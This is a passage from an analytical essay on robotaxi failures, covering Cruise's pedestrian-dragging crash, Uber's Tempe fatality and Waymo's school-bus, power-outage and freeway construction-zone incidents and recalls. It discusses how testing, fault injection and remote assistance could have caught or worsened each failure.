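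Her lower legs were visible to a side camera the whole time, but the software did not track them. Her body resisted the taxi's movement and one wheel turned at a different rate from the others, which the software treated as a malfunction, so it stopped the taxi. According to Koopman, the maneuver might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. The collision software had failed to stop the taxi, and the check that did was a general one for odd wheel behavior, with no model of a trapped person. She survived with severe injuries.

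### Stopping or pulling over

Cruise had a reasonable motive for making its cars pull over, because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash or block an ambulance. San Francisco's emergency services had complained dozens of times about robotaxis getting in the way. Koopman suggests that this criticism may have led Cruise to make its cars pull over immediately, though the public reports do not confirm it. Stopping suddenly is also risky, and Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* warns that unexpected braking can cause a closely following vehicle to rear-end one of its cars.

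But driving off with someone underneath is much worse than blocking the lane. If it does 10,000 units of expected harm and blocking the lane does 1, pulling over is better only when the chance that someone is underneath is below 1 in 10,000. A car that has just hit a person would need very good evidence to put the chance that low, but the Cruise taxi had only a position estimate from broken tracking.

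The taxi could also have waited for help. It started a request to the remote assistance centre in Arizona but moved before getting an answer. Waiting even a minute would have done little harm and given staff a chance to look at the video. Remote assistance can fail too, as it later did for Waymo's cars during a power cut, but there is a strong case for using it when a car has just run someone over.

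A rule to stay put after any collision with a person would have prevented the dragging, though it would need a few exceptions, such as when a nearby vehicle is on fire.

### What followed for Uber and Cruise

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash, and Arizona suspended its testing a week later. In December 2018 Uber resumed testing on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph and with two employees in each car. The new software kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, allowed for jaywalkers and no longer delayed emergency braking. Uber also left the Volvo's own emergency braking on.

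The way Cruise described the crash made its trouble worse. By the next morning more than 100 employees knew about the dragging, but the company did not mention it when it briefed state and federal regulators. It planned to play the full video and let them ask questions, but internet problems probably kept some of them from seeing it clearly. The law firm Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise had meant to mislead regulators, but blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward them.

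California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. The federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, investigated whether Cruise's cars took enough care around pedestrians. Cruise's chief executive resigned, nine other executives lost their jobs and the company laid off 24 percent of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Cruise later left the robotaxi business, as NBC Miami reported.

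### Was either crash unforeseeable?

Uber's software did not model jaywalking, although the company had foreseen it. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and drivers told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers. Uber also trained its drivers on a closed course where motorized dummies stepped into the road.

The San Francisco crash is a harder case. Koopman reports that Cruise staff, in their first analysis, called the scenario an "insane hypothetical". Almost any accident seems unforeseeable if described in enough detail. This one does sound far-fetched when the description includes a jaywalker, a hit-and-run driver and a body thrown between lanes, but most of those details were irrelevant to the dragging.

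Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes the defect much more simply, saying that the car might wrongly pull over after hitting a pedestrian low on the ground in front of it. That person could equally be a fallen cyclist or a drunk person lying in the road. Koopman also considers it quite foreseeable that a car will knock a pedestrian into another lane.

Cruise estimated that a collision of this kind, with a risk of serious injury, could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The recall covered 950 cars. If each drove 20,000 miles a year, the fleet would have one such collision every six months at the higher rate, or every five years at the lower. The risk for any one car was low, but Cruise planned to expand, and a larger fleet would have these collisions more often.

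In May 2025, after the Cruise crash had become famous, someone on an electric scooter ran into a stationary robotaxi from another company, Zoox, and fell beside it. The robotaxi then began to move but did not touch the rider again. According to Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), the software could lose track of a person lying next to the vehicle when it was moving very slowly. The technical cause was different from Cruise's, but both companies' software could start a car moving without accounting for a person on the ground nearby.

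So designers could have foreseen the important part of each crash. In Tempe, they left a common human act out of the model. In San Francisco, they had planned for collisions with people, but the rule meant to reduce danger after a collision depended on knowing where the person was.

### What a test would have needed

Testing for the Tempe failure required only a dummy pushing a bicycle across a road with no crosswalk, at night, in front of a car travelling at about 45 mph. After the crash, Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the scene on a closed course with an ordinary Volvo of the same model. Using its standard emergency braking, the car either avoided the dummy or slowed substantially before hitting it. Volvo also simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed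 perfect sensors.

Uber's software might have passed a test that used a dummy without a bicycle. If it had labelled the dummy a pedestrian throughout, it could have kept the dummy's earlier positions and used them to predict the crossing. The testers might then have concluded that the software could handle jaywalkers. They could also have replayed a recorded object to the software, changed its label halfway and checked whether the predicted path jumped. That would have exposed the loss of the object's earlier positions without the need to stage a street scene.

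Uber later simulated the crash with its September 2018 software. The simulated car classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. The result is encouraging, but it does not show how the software would handle a different unforeseen situation, because Uber had changed several things at once and already knew which scene it would face.

To reveal the Cruise failure, testers needed to put a dummy lying low in front of the car and keep the test running after the impact. A test that checks only whether the car avoids a collision ends too early to show the car dragging someone. A simulator that gives the software the dummy's true position would not have been enough either, because the fault was in working out that position. Test driving was also unlikely to expose the fault, because Cruise's cars had covered only a little over five million miles before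 the crash, half the distance in which the company expected one such collision even at the higher rate.

A test on a track with an accurate map could also have missed the problem, because the taxi was already in the outermost lane and might have stayed put even after misreading the collision. Testers can look for such faults by deliberately giving the software false information, which engineers call fault injection. Here they could have moved the lane edge on the map and shifted the person's recorded position a few feet to one side, then checked whether the car stayed still.

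## Waymo cars and stopped school buses, 2025 and 2026

When an American school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign on an arm. The law requires other drivers to stop and stay stopped. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis in Austin, Texas, repeatedly slowed or stopped for these buses and then drove past while the arm was still out. Waymo grew out of Google's self-driving car project.

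Uber's and Cruise's software failed because it misread a pedestrian. Waymo traced many of its violations to two sensible rules that began to conflict after engineers changed another part of the software.

### Stay put, or get out of the way

One rule was to remain stopped for a school bus showing its signals. The other was to avoid holding up "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains how the two came into conflict. In outline, the software worked like this:

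1. The car detects a school bus with its signals on, and slows or stops.
2. The software predicts what the bus and other road users intend to do.
3. From these predictions, it determines whether the car is impeding a priority vehicle.
4. If it is, the car moves.

The rule about priority vehicles had been in the software for some time without causing this behavior. A release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed the prediction method in step 2. After that, the software sometimes classified a stopped car as being in the way of the school bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on.

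Let S mean that the bus is showing its signals, and I that the software has determined the car is impeding a priority vehicle. The old software behaved as if it followed this instruction:

if I, move; otherwise, if S, stay

The corrected software behaves as if the order were reversed:

if S, stay; otherwise, if I, move

Waymo's real code is surely less tidy, but the sketch shows why the fault could stay hidden. As long as conditions I and S were never true at the same time, both versions produced the same driving. Waymo's software had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, and none of those miles could have shown which rule would take priority.

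A stopped school bus is among the most foreseeable street scenes, and Waymo's designers had a rule for it. They seem to have missed the case in which the software determined both that the bus was showing its signals and that the car was in the way. A software update can therefore create a situation that the designers did not model, even when nothing on the street has changed.

### How testing could miss the conflict

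The recall report does not describe the tests Waymo ran before the August release, so any explanation of why they missed the problem is partly guesswork. Testing each rule alone would not have exposed it, because the same car could pass one test by stopping for a school bus and another by clearing the way for a city bus.

Tests of the new prediction method might have shown an improvement. Engineers can test such a method by comparing its predictions with what road users did next. Because stopped school buses are a small part of all traffic, a new method can be more accurate on average while getting worse around them.

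Some bus tests may also have ended too early, just as a test that stopped at the collision would have missed the Cruise failure. A tester who records a pass as soon as the car stops will not see it start again ten seconds later. The test has to run until the bus retracts its arm, preferably with other vehicles waiting nearby.

Testing every combination of rules would be a lot of work, because 100 rules make 4,950 pairs. A change to the predictions could disturb any pair that depends on them. But engineers could record which predictions each rule uses and retest only the rules that use the changed ones. They could also use fault injection, forcing the software to treat the car as an obstruction while a simulated bus has its arm out. One such run could have exposed the wrong priority, even if the prediction error was rare.

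Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, asks whether the behavior was old or new and, if it was old, why Waymo had not dealt with it. If it was new, the company's safe miles were driven with different software and did not predict how the new version would treat school buses. The recall report supports the view that this fault was new. Past mileage is still some evidence about unchanged parts of the software, but here a change in one part altered the effect of another part that Waymo had not changed.

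### From the first event to the recall

On 22 September, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and continued before the arm came in. Waymo's own monitoring detected this event, the first that the company later linked to the fault. On the same day in Atlanta, a Waymo car came out of a side street, stopped, and drove around the front of a school bus, close to children getting off. NHTSA opened a federal investigation on 17 October because of media coverage of the Atlanta incident (*ODI Resume*, 2025).

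That month Waymo's engineers investigated a rise in the rate at which its cars were passing buses, and found the conflict. The company installed a correction on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. On 24 November Topka (2025), who directs NHTSA's defect investigations, asked whether Waymo would file a recall, and the company's safety board decided to do so eight days later. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles and was a formal notice about software that Waymo had already replaced. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, and reported no collisions.

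Monitoring on the road found within weeks what testing had missed. Such monitoring is a reasonable backup to testing if the early failures are harmless. But NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* describes a November video in which a car stopped for a student and then accelerated before the student was out of the road.

### Austin's count before and after the fix

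Austin's school district has cameras on its buses that record passing cars, and its police review the videos before sending a citation. Its running total for Waymo, starting in August 2025, went up as follows:

| Date | Violations so far | State of the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Late October | 12 | Not yet installed |
| 14 November | 19 | Partly installed |
| 1 December | 20 | Installed on all cars |
| Mid-January | 24 | Installed on all cars |

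Published totals for December and January differ by one or two. The school district, Austin ISD (2025), complained on 20 November that five violations had happened after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place. It concluded that the updates were "clearly not working as intended". That conclusion was premature, because the last of the five was on 14 November and some cars did not get the new software until 17 November. Another five violations happened after 17 November, and they are much better evidence that the updates were not working as intended.

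Austin's figures are consistent with either a real improvement after the fix or none. The district had put the earlier rate at 1.5 violations a week. The period from 17 November to mid-January was about eight weeks, and holidays probably took up three of them. At the earlier rate, the remaining five or so school weeks would have produced about eight violations, and the cameras recorded five. If violations occur independently, a count that low would happen by chance about one time in five even if the rate had not changed.

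The district's numbers are further evidence that the conflict between the two rules was never the whole problem. By 14 November it had recorded 19 violations, but Waymo linked only 12 citations to the fault, which leaves at least seven not linked to it. Some of the videos showed cars driving past the first stop arm and halting abruptly beside the bus, whereas the recall report describes cars that slowed or stopped correctly and then set off too soon. In the Atlanta case, Waymo said that the bus was blocking a driveway its car was leaving and that the lights and stop sign were not visible, which sounds more like a perception problem.

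In early December the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers, and Waymo brought two cars for a four-hour session. Waymo described the session as collecting data on light patterns and conditions. The district's transportation director said there were two or three more violations afterwards, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Tests in a parking lot can show whether the cameras detect each kind of flashing light, but they can show little about what the software predicts when a bus stops on a busy road with traffic behind it.

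### A question from the car and a wrong answer

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up children. It was daylight, the weather was clear, and the bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop, according to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

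Three other cars then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car went by. A worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still extended. The car behind it followed, and nobody was hurt.

The car behaved correctly until the answer arrived, stopping and referring the question to a person. It already had the corrected software, and nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that the August fault played any part. A ranking that puts the bus first does not help once the answer has led the car to treat the bus as having no active signals.

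The NTSB has not yet determined why the worker answered "No". The video may have been poor, the worker may have misread it, or other cars driving past may have made it look as if the bus was not loading. Each of these problems would need a different remedy, so it is too early to blame the worker for carelessness.

Whatever the reason, the design let one worker's one-word answer decide whether the car moved. A wrong "yes" causes a short wait, but a wrong "no" sends the car past children who may be crossing, so the car could have required confirmation before acting on a "no". For example, it could have waited until a second worker agreed, or until its own cameras no longer detected flashing lights. Either rule would cause some unnecessary delays. Asking a person helps only if the person is more reliable than the car on that question, and the NTSB's account includes only one answer, which is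 not enough to judge by.

On 3 December, less than six weeks before the incident, NHTSA (2025) sent Waymo a letter asking about the role of remote assistance around stopped school buses and the criteria for letting a car proceed.

### The recall query of November 2026

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether an earlier remedy was adequate. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), which quotes the agency's filing, NHTSA had identified "a large number of reported incidents", most of which happened after 17 November 2025. The filing lists eight citations from Austin, but the total number of incidents is confidential.

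The fault was in most cars for about nine weeks, from mid-September, when the August release had reached them, until the fix on 17 November. Perhaps 35 school weeks then passed before the query. If NHTSA counted incidents right up to the query, most of them could have happened after the fix even if the weekly rate had dropped by almost three-quarters.

Waymo's own defence makes that reading less favourable to the company. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has "received no citations since March 2026", The Straits Times reported in *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. If incidents also mostly ended in March, the later ones fell within about 13 school weeks. For the later incidents to outnumber the earlier ones, the weekly rate in that period can have dropped by at most about 30 percent. Both calculations assume that the earlier incidents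 all happened in the nine weeks before the fix was complete, and neither allows for growth in the number of buses the cars met.

On the other hand, the claim about citations, if true, is good evidence of improvement since March. After the November fix, Austin was still recording about one violation per school week. At that pace, it would have recorded about 20 more in the roughly 20 school weeks between the end of March and the query, so zero is very unlikely to be luck. But citations depend on someone recording the car. Koopman notes that most reports came from Austin because its buses had cameras, while those from Atlanta depended on witnesses.

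The query may show that the November fix did not work, or that it worked and other faults caused the later incidents, as appears to have happened on 12 January. The answer determines what Waymo has to repair.

### The comparison with human drivers

In December 2025 Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, said the update had improved performance around school buses to "a level better than human drivers", according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). Human drivers set a low standard. On 12 January, five human drivers passed the same bus as the Waymo car. By then Austin had issued more than 7,000 citations to all drivers since the start of the school year, including 24 to Waymo, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*.

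That is about one citation in 290. Waymo's cars did better than average only if they accounted for more than one in 290 of all encounters with stopped school buses in the city. Waymo has said that its cars handle "thousands" of such encounters a week across the country, but that figure is too vague and covers too many cities to show whether they did. Koopman roughly estimated that Waymo's record was perhaps ten times worse than human drivers'. Both sides need to know how many stopped school buses each Waymo car had encountered, which NHTSA asked in its December letter.

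Austin's police compared Waymo with people who had received citations. About 98 percent of those cited in the first semester did not receive a second citation, whereas Waymo kept getting them. The comparison is a little unfair to the company, because a fleet encounters far more buses than one commuter does. Still, it is reasonable to expect a fleet to improve faster than a commuter, because all its cars run the same software and correcting a mistake once should correct it in every car.

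How dangerous each violation is also matters. Waymo points out that its sensors still worked while its cars were passing buses, so a car could brake if a child appeared. A separate incident gives some support for this. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a girl who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near her school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo said that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her, and that by its own model an attentive human would have hit her at about 14 mph. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that she had minor injuries. Fast braking can make a collision less severe, but it did not prevent this one. Traffic stops for school buses so that children's safety does not depend on anyone reacting in time.

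The comparison with human drivers also affected Waymo's response when Austin's school district asked it to suspend service from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. The company refused, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*. Replacing Waymo's cars with human drivers during those hours would have put children at slightly more risk if the cars were safer around buses, but if they were worse, it would have prevented violations, whatever their cause. Because the encounter figures were unsettled and violations were still occurring, the district had the better argument. Koopman suggests less drastic measures, such as putting safety drivers in the cars or using bus-tracking apps to keep the cars away from stops.

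### Putting the bus first

Waymo changed the software so that it no longer ranks getting out of the way above staying stopped for a school bus with its signals on. This is operational morality, and it is a good choice here because the wait is usually short and the change protects children even if a future release again mispredicts who wants to get past. If Waymo had corrected only the predictions, another bad prediction could have caused the same behavior.

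But a ranking ignores how much is at stake on each side. Delaying a city bus for ten seconds and delaying an ambulance for several minutes both break the rule about priority vehicles. If an ambulance were stuck behind a Waymo car on a narrow street while a school bus loaded ahead, a sensible driver in the car's place might pull onto the verge without passing the bus, making way for the ambulance without endangering the children. A car that ranks staying still above moving would stay where it was. Forbidding the car to pass the bus, rather than to move at all, would help, but somebody has to notice the difference in advance.

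A strict ranking also needs an exception. If a bus breaks down with its stop arm jammed open, a car that always puts the bus first will wait until someone tows the bus away, so a person must be able to give the car permission to go. The wrong "No" from Michigan let the car go in much the same way, so whoever designs this exception has to decide how much evidence it should require.

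## Waymo cars in a power cut, in closed lanes and at emergency scenes, 2025 and 2026

On Saturday, 20 December 2025, a power failure left nearly a third of San Francisco without electricity. Traffic lights went dark on major streets, and police directed traffic by hand. Waymo cars stopped in intersections and traffic lanes, in places blocking one another. Some waited too long for answers from remote workers. About three weeks later, a remote worker in Michigan gave a Waymo car the wrong answer about a school bus.

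Waymo's engineers had foreseen dark traffic lights. Waymo explains in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that its cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, and that they crossed more than 7,000 on the day of the power cut. But a car sometimes requests confirmation from remote assistance staff before it crosses. The power cut caused a spike in these requests, the staff fell behind, and the delayed cars added to the congestion. Waymo then paused its service in the area, had the cars pull over and park, and returned them to their depots in waves.

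Waymo gave no figures for requests, waiting times or stalled cars, so nobody outside the company can calculate a success rate from the 7,000 crossings.

### Why the answers came too late

An example with invented figures shows how this can happen. Suppose 600 cars are working in the affected area, and ten remote workers each take half a minute to answer a question, so together they can answer 20 a minute. On a normal day each car sends one question an hour, so the workers receive ten a minute. They are busy half the time, and cars rarely wait.

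When the power cut turns off the traffic lights, each car reaches a dark light every two minutes and asks for confirmation at one in five, so it sends a question after every ten minutes of driving. Leaving aside their other questions, the 600 cars send 60 a minute, three times as many as the workers can answer, and the queue at first grows by 40 cars a minute.

The queue stops growing eventually, because a waiting car sends no new questions. It levels off when the cars that are still driving send exactly 20 questions a minute, which takes 200 cars. The other 400 are standing in the street. At 20 answers a minute, each of them waits 20 minutes for a reply that takes half a minute to give. If N is the number of cars, T the minutes of driving between questions, and c the number of answers per minute, then roughly

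waiting cars = N − c × T

whenever that number is above zero.

In the example, a test of one car at a dark traffic light would go well, because the car would get an answer from remote staff in half a minute and cross. A test of 50 cars would also go well. The problem appears only above about 200 cars, so testers would have to simulate the whole fleet and its remote staff to find it. Consistent with the example, Waymo says its practice of asking for confirmation dates from its early deployment and worked in smaller outages.

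On a normal day, the cars' requests for help are mostly unrelated to one another. A power cut causes hundreds of cars to send requests at the same time for the same reason. Similarly, one missing set of equipment may have removed two of the Tornado's protections together.

With 20 workers instead of ten, 200 cars would still be waiting for five minutes each. If the cars asked at only one dark light in 50, they would send six questions a minute and the queue would disappear. Waymo took a similar approach, giving its cars information about power outages so that they could cross "more decisively". When cars ask less often, people have fewer chances to catch a mistake. The change is still worthwhile if the workers almost always confirmed what the car was about to do, and Waymo must have records that would show whether they did.

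Outsiders cannot check whether Waymo now has enough staff for its fleet. US Senator Markey (2026) questioned seven companies about remote assistance and reported that they had refused to disclose how often their staff step in.

### Where a car should wait

Delays are longer on real streets than in the example, where every car gets its answer in turn and none obstructs another. If the first car in a blocked lane is 300th in the queue for answers, the cars behind it can't move even after they receive theirs. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith noted that pictures of the outage showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. He pointed out that clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first, which is hard for a system that treats each car as independent.

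Smith, a legal scholar, also questions whether stopping in a traffic lane should count as a proper fallback. Under the industry standard J3016, a "level 4" vehicle can reach a minimal risk condition without human help, but the standard sets no minimum safety level for that condition. Smith has argued for years that it should. He thinks a car that pauses in moving traffic where a human driver would not is arguably only level 3, where the system may rely on a person to take over.

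The effect on the people behind a stopped car matters more than the label given to the stop. When a city's traffic lights fail, hundreds of cars waiting as a precaution can delay an ambulance. A time limit would help. For example, a car that had received no answer after a minute could move to the kerb and wait there. Pulling over can be dangerous, as the Cruise crash showed, but the danger is small when the car has not hit anybody.

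Waymo eventually told its cars to park. The company could have planned for this earlier, because people who study these vehicles already knew about the problem. Smith called the conditions "unusual – but still foreseeable". Smith and Matt Wansley had called for emergency plans that account for remote assistants being overwhelmed, and in late 2024 a federal advisory committee had recommended "break-the-glass" plans for emergencies.

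### Past the signs and between the cones

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025, in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix. On 11 April 2026 one of its cars in Phoenix drove past a ramp closure sign into a freeway construction zone, and on 19 April five more did the same. Road crews had planned these closures. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars get information about closures and respond to them.

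On 18 May seven Waymo cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into active construction. Elliot Slade and his fiancée were riding in a Waymo that went through a construction zone that month. He described warning signs, lights and police in the distance, and said the car sped up. He thought they were going to die, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The car eventually left the freeway and stopped in a residential neighborhood. None of the 13 entries into construction zones in April and May caused a collision or an injury, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones*.

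Waymo stopped freeway driving again on 19 May and decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 vehicles. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

A car that does not recognise a row of cones as a closure needs better perception. If it recognises the closure but drives in to avoid another hazard, the fault is in how its software sets priorities, as it was when cars moved off to clear the way for a school bus. A test with cones on an otherwise empty road could expose the first fault but not the second, which appears only when there is another hazard to avoid. Waymo does not state how many of the seven cars had each fault.

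The remedy was new software that recognises construction zones better and gives them "more appropriate" priority over other hazards. It also slows the car when it detects that it may be in a construction zone. This last change is perhaps the best, because it does not depend on a certain detection, and slowing down for a few construction zones that aren't there does little harm. The new priority is harder to judge, because if a truck overturns ahead, a closed lane may be the safest place to steer when it is empty and the worst when workers are in it.

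Published accounts differ on when the cars returned to freeways. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* gives July, and Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, gives only "later in the year". According to Waymo's amended filing of 2 July, the company began updating the cars on 16 June, began to resume freeway driving on 25 June, and had updated every car by 29 June. Because the return was gradual, many passengers may not have had freeway rides again until July.

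### The traffic break and the California ban

The new software did not keep the cars out of closed lanes for long. Cars entered closed lanes eight more times between 1 October and 6 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). These entries presumably include three cars that drove into an active construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. Waymo changed its software on 6 November so that the cars would encounter closed lanes less often. Three days later, three cars entered lanes that crews had closed with cones, according to the recall notice cited in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026).

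Also on 6 November, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco came up behind a traffic break. In a traffic break, one or more police cars turn on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes to hold back traffic, usually so that someone can clear debris or a crash ahead. The Waymo car tried to get past, briefly using the shoulder, until an officer swerved in front of it.

In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls encountering a traffic break for the first time after moving to California. Hogan had never heard of one and was confused, but slowed down and stayed behind the police because an officer swerving with lights on probably did not want to be passed. This is one driver's recollection, but most people would surely do the same. A general understanding of what police cars with flashing lights are for was enough for Hogan to respond without a rule about traffic breaks.

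On 11 November, California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways, for testing as well as for carrying passengers. It called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering construction zones where people were working, even after an earlier restriction and corrective action by Waymo. Waymo stopped freeway rides in its other markets the same day but continued testing with people at the wheel, according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026). The public learned of the ban six days later.

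On 19 November Waymo filed another recall over closed freeway lanes, covering 4,488 vehicles. The temporary remedy was to keep the vehicles off freeways.

### The letter about "edge cases"

On 8 July, between the two freeway recalls, the federal regulator wrote to every developer of driverless cars. The letter from NHTSA (2026) described "a clear pattern" of driverless vehicles getting in the way of police and other first responders. Some had driven into emergency scenes, some had blocked ambulances or firefighters, and others had failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire or traffic cones. Jonathan Morrison, who heads the agency, wrote that such scenes are not rare or extreme "edge cases" and that failing to handle them is a "functional insufficiency". He asked developers to make the problem a priority and planned to meet them by the end of the month.

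Engineers use "edge case" for a situation at the limits of what a system will meet. Such a situation can be rare for one person and common across a large fleet. Suppose, using an invented rate, that a car meets an emergency scene on one trip in 1,000. Someone who makes two trips a day would see one about every 16 months. Waymo provides more than half a million trips a week, so its cars would meet at least 500 emergency scenes a week. The same calculation applies to anything else a driver sees about once a year.

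Morrison is therefore right to reject the term. The letter is weaker as evidence about any one company, because it does not name Waymo or any other and gives no count of incidents. A developer could also fairly answer that "emergency scene" is too broad a category to specify what a car should do, since a fire engine across two lanes, a policeman waving a torch and a hose lying in the road require different responses.

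A crash on 8 May shows how much detail such a specification needs. An officer directing traffic by hand signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it did. Cross traffic then briefly hid the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and hit a vehicle coming out from behind a large obstruction, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* confirms that the officer was temporarily out of view.

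The car had recognized the signal, but its software apparently treated the order to stop as finished once the officer was out of sight. Such an order lasts until the officer lifts it. Uber's software had a similar fault, as it discarded Elaine Herzberg's earlier positions when they were most needed. Testers could stage the intersection scene cheaply by having an actor stop the car and then driving a van between them. Waymo finished installing a correction on 6 November, six months after the crash.

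### Unforeseeable, or only left out

A situation can be missing from a robot's rules because nobody could have thought of it, or because somebody thought of it and the designers did not cover it well enough. The two cases look the same from inside the car, but a company can find most situations of the second kind by asking people who already know about them, which it cannot do for unforeseeable events. Highway patrol officers know how a traffic break works, road crews know where they will put their cones next week, and power companies know how large an outage can get.

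All of Waymo's difficulties here arose in situations that were foreseeable but not adequately covered. Waymo had a rule for dark traffic lights, but too few people to answer its cars' requests when thousands of lights failed at once. Its cars had encountered cones and closed ramps for as long as they had driven on freeways, and California police routinely perform traffic breaks.

Waymo attributes the closed-lane recall to "unusual circumstances". As with the Cruise crash, perhaps only the details were unusual. Roadworks often produce sudden braking and merging traffic, so a hazard beside a row of cones is one of the first combinations a tester should try. A fairer defence of the company is that the list of known situations is very long and some gaps become visible only when thousands of cars are on the road, although this is a weaker explanation for the eleventh incident of a given kind than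 for the first.

Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, thinks automated cars are safer than human drivers but often "can't understand context", according to WPXI's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026). If Riggs is right, a longer list of programmed cases would help only to a limited extent. A car could have entries for police cars, flashing lights and slow traffic, and still try to overtake a traffic break.

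### What a repair carries over

Waymo repaired its freeway driving several times in 2026, each time after cars had entered a closed lane or ramp.

| Date | What the cars did | What Waymo changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix | Better information about closures and response to them |
| 18 May | Seven drove between cones in the Bay Area | Software to recognise construction zones and give them priority |
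| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more entries into closed lanes | Software to reduce exposure to closed lanes |
| 9 November | Three entered lanes closed with cones | No driverless freeway trips |

The April repair covered planned closures, and in May the cars drove in through a row of cones. The June software also improved the response to emergency vehicles, but according to Waymo this applied when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone. A traffic break can happen on an open freeway with no cones, so the improvement may not have been active on 6 November, when the car needed it.

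The repairs may have achieved something. There were 13 entries in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, compared with 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November, but Waymo had meanwhile added freeway service in Miami and Austin, so the number of entries per mile may well have fallen. The entries also came in clusters, with five on one day in Phoenix and seven on one day in the Bay Area, probably because cars with identical software were meeting the same closures. The 13 entries in spring may therefore amount to only three or four separate mistakes, too few to measure a trend.

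Before engineers release a repair, they can check how well it carries over to other situations by designing it from some of the known incidents and testing it on the rest. If they repair the software using only the May cones and it also stops at the Phoenix ramp signs, they have some evidence that it recognises closures in general. If they use every incident in the design, a pass on those same scenes shows only that the car can now handle those scenes. Even if they hold some incidents back, they would still need new scenes from people outside the team, because they have already seen the ones they held back.

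The other fix is to keep the cars away from the problem. On 20 April an empty Waymo car in San Antonio detected deep water on a road with a 40 mph limit and slowed down, but still drove in, and the flood washed it off the road. That day Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads that might flood, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). These restrictions took effect at once and did not depend on the cars' own decisions, but they did not improve how the cars respond to water.

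The first restrictions depended on knowing where the water would be, and they were apparently too narrow. In May Waymo paused its service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets. By October the company said it had fixed the problem, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026).

Banning Waymo's cars from freeways is more dependable because it keeps them out of closed freeway lanes altogether. But they still encounter cones, roadworks and police officers on city streets, at lower speeds.

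### Waymo's defence and the position in December

Waymo calls the freeway episodes "largely isolated incidents" and stresses that nobody was hurt in them. It calls its recalls "standard steps" in improving its technology. It also says its driverless cars have 95 percent fewer serious crashes and 82 percent fewer crashes that cause injuries than human drivers. An analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) shows that the company's crash rate per mile is falling, which gives it some independent support.

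If the company's figures are right, they are a strong argument for having the cars on the road, but a much weaker one for letting them back on freeways now. A car that speeds past road workers and happens to miss them adds nothing to the crash statistics. Most of Waymo's record also probably comes from city streets, because its passengers have used freeways only since November 2025. The ban does harm if people take human-driven cars on the freeway instead and those are more dangerous. But the road workers had not agreed to the risk, and Waymo's previous repairs had not reliably protected them, so California had good reason to act before anyone was hurt.

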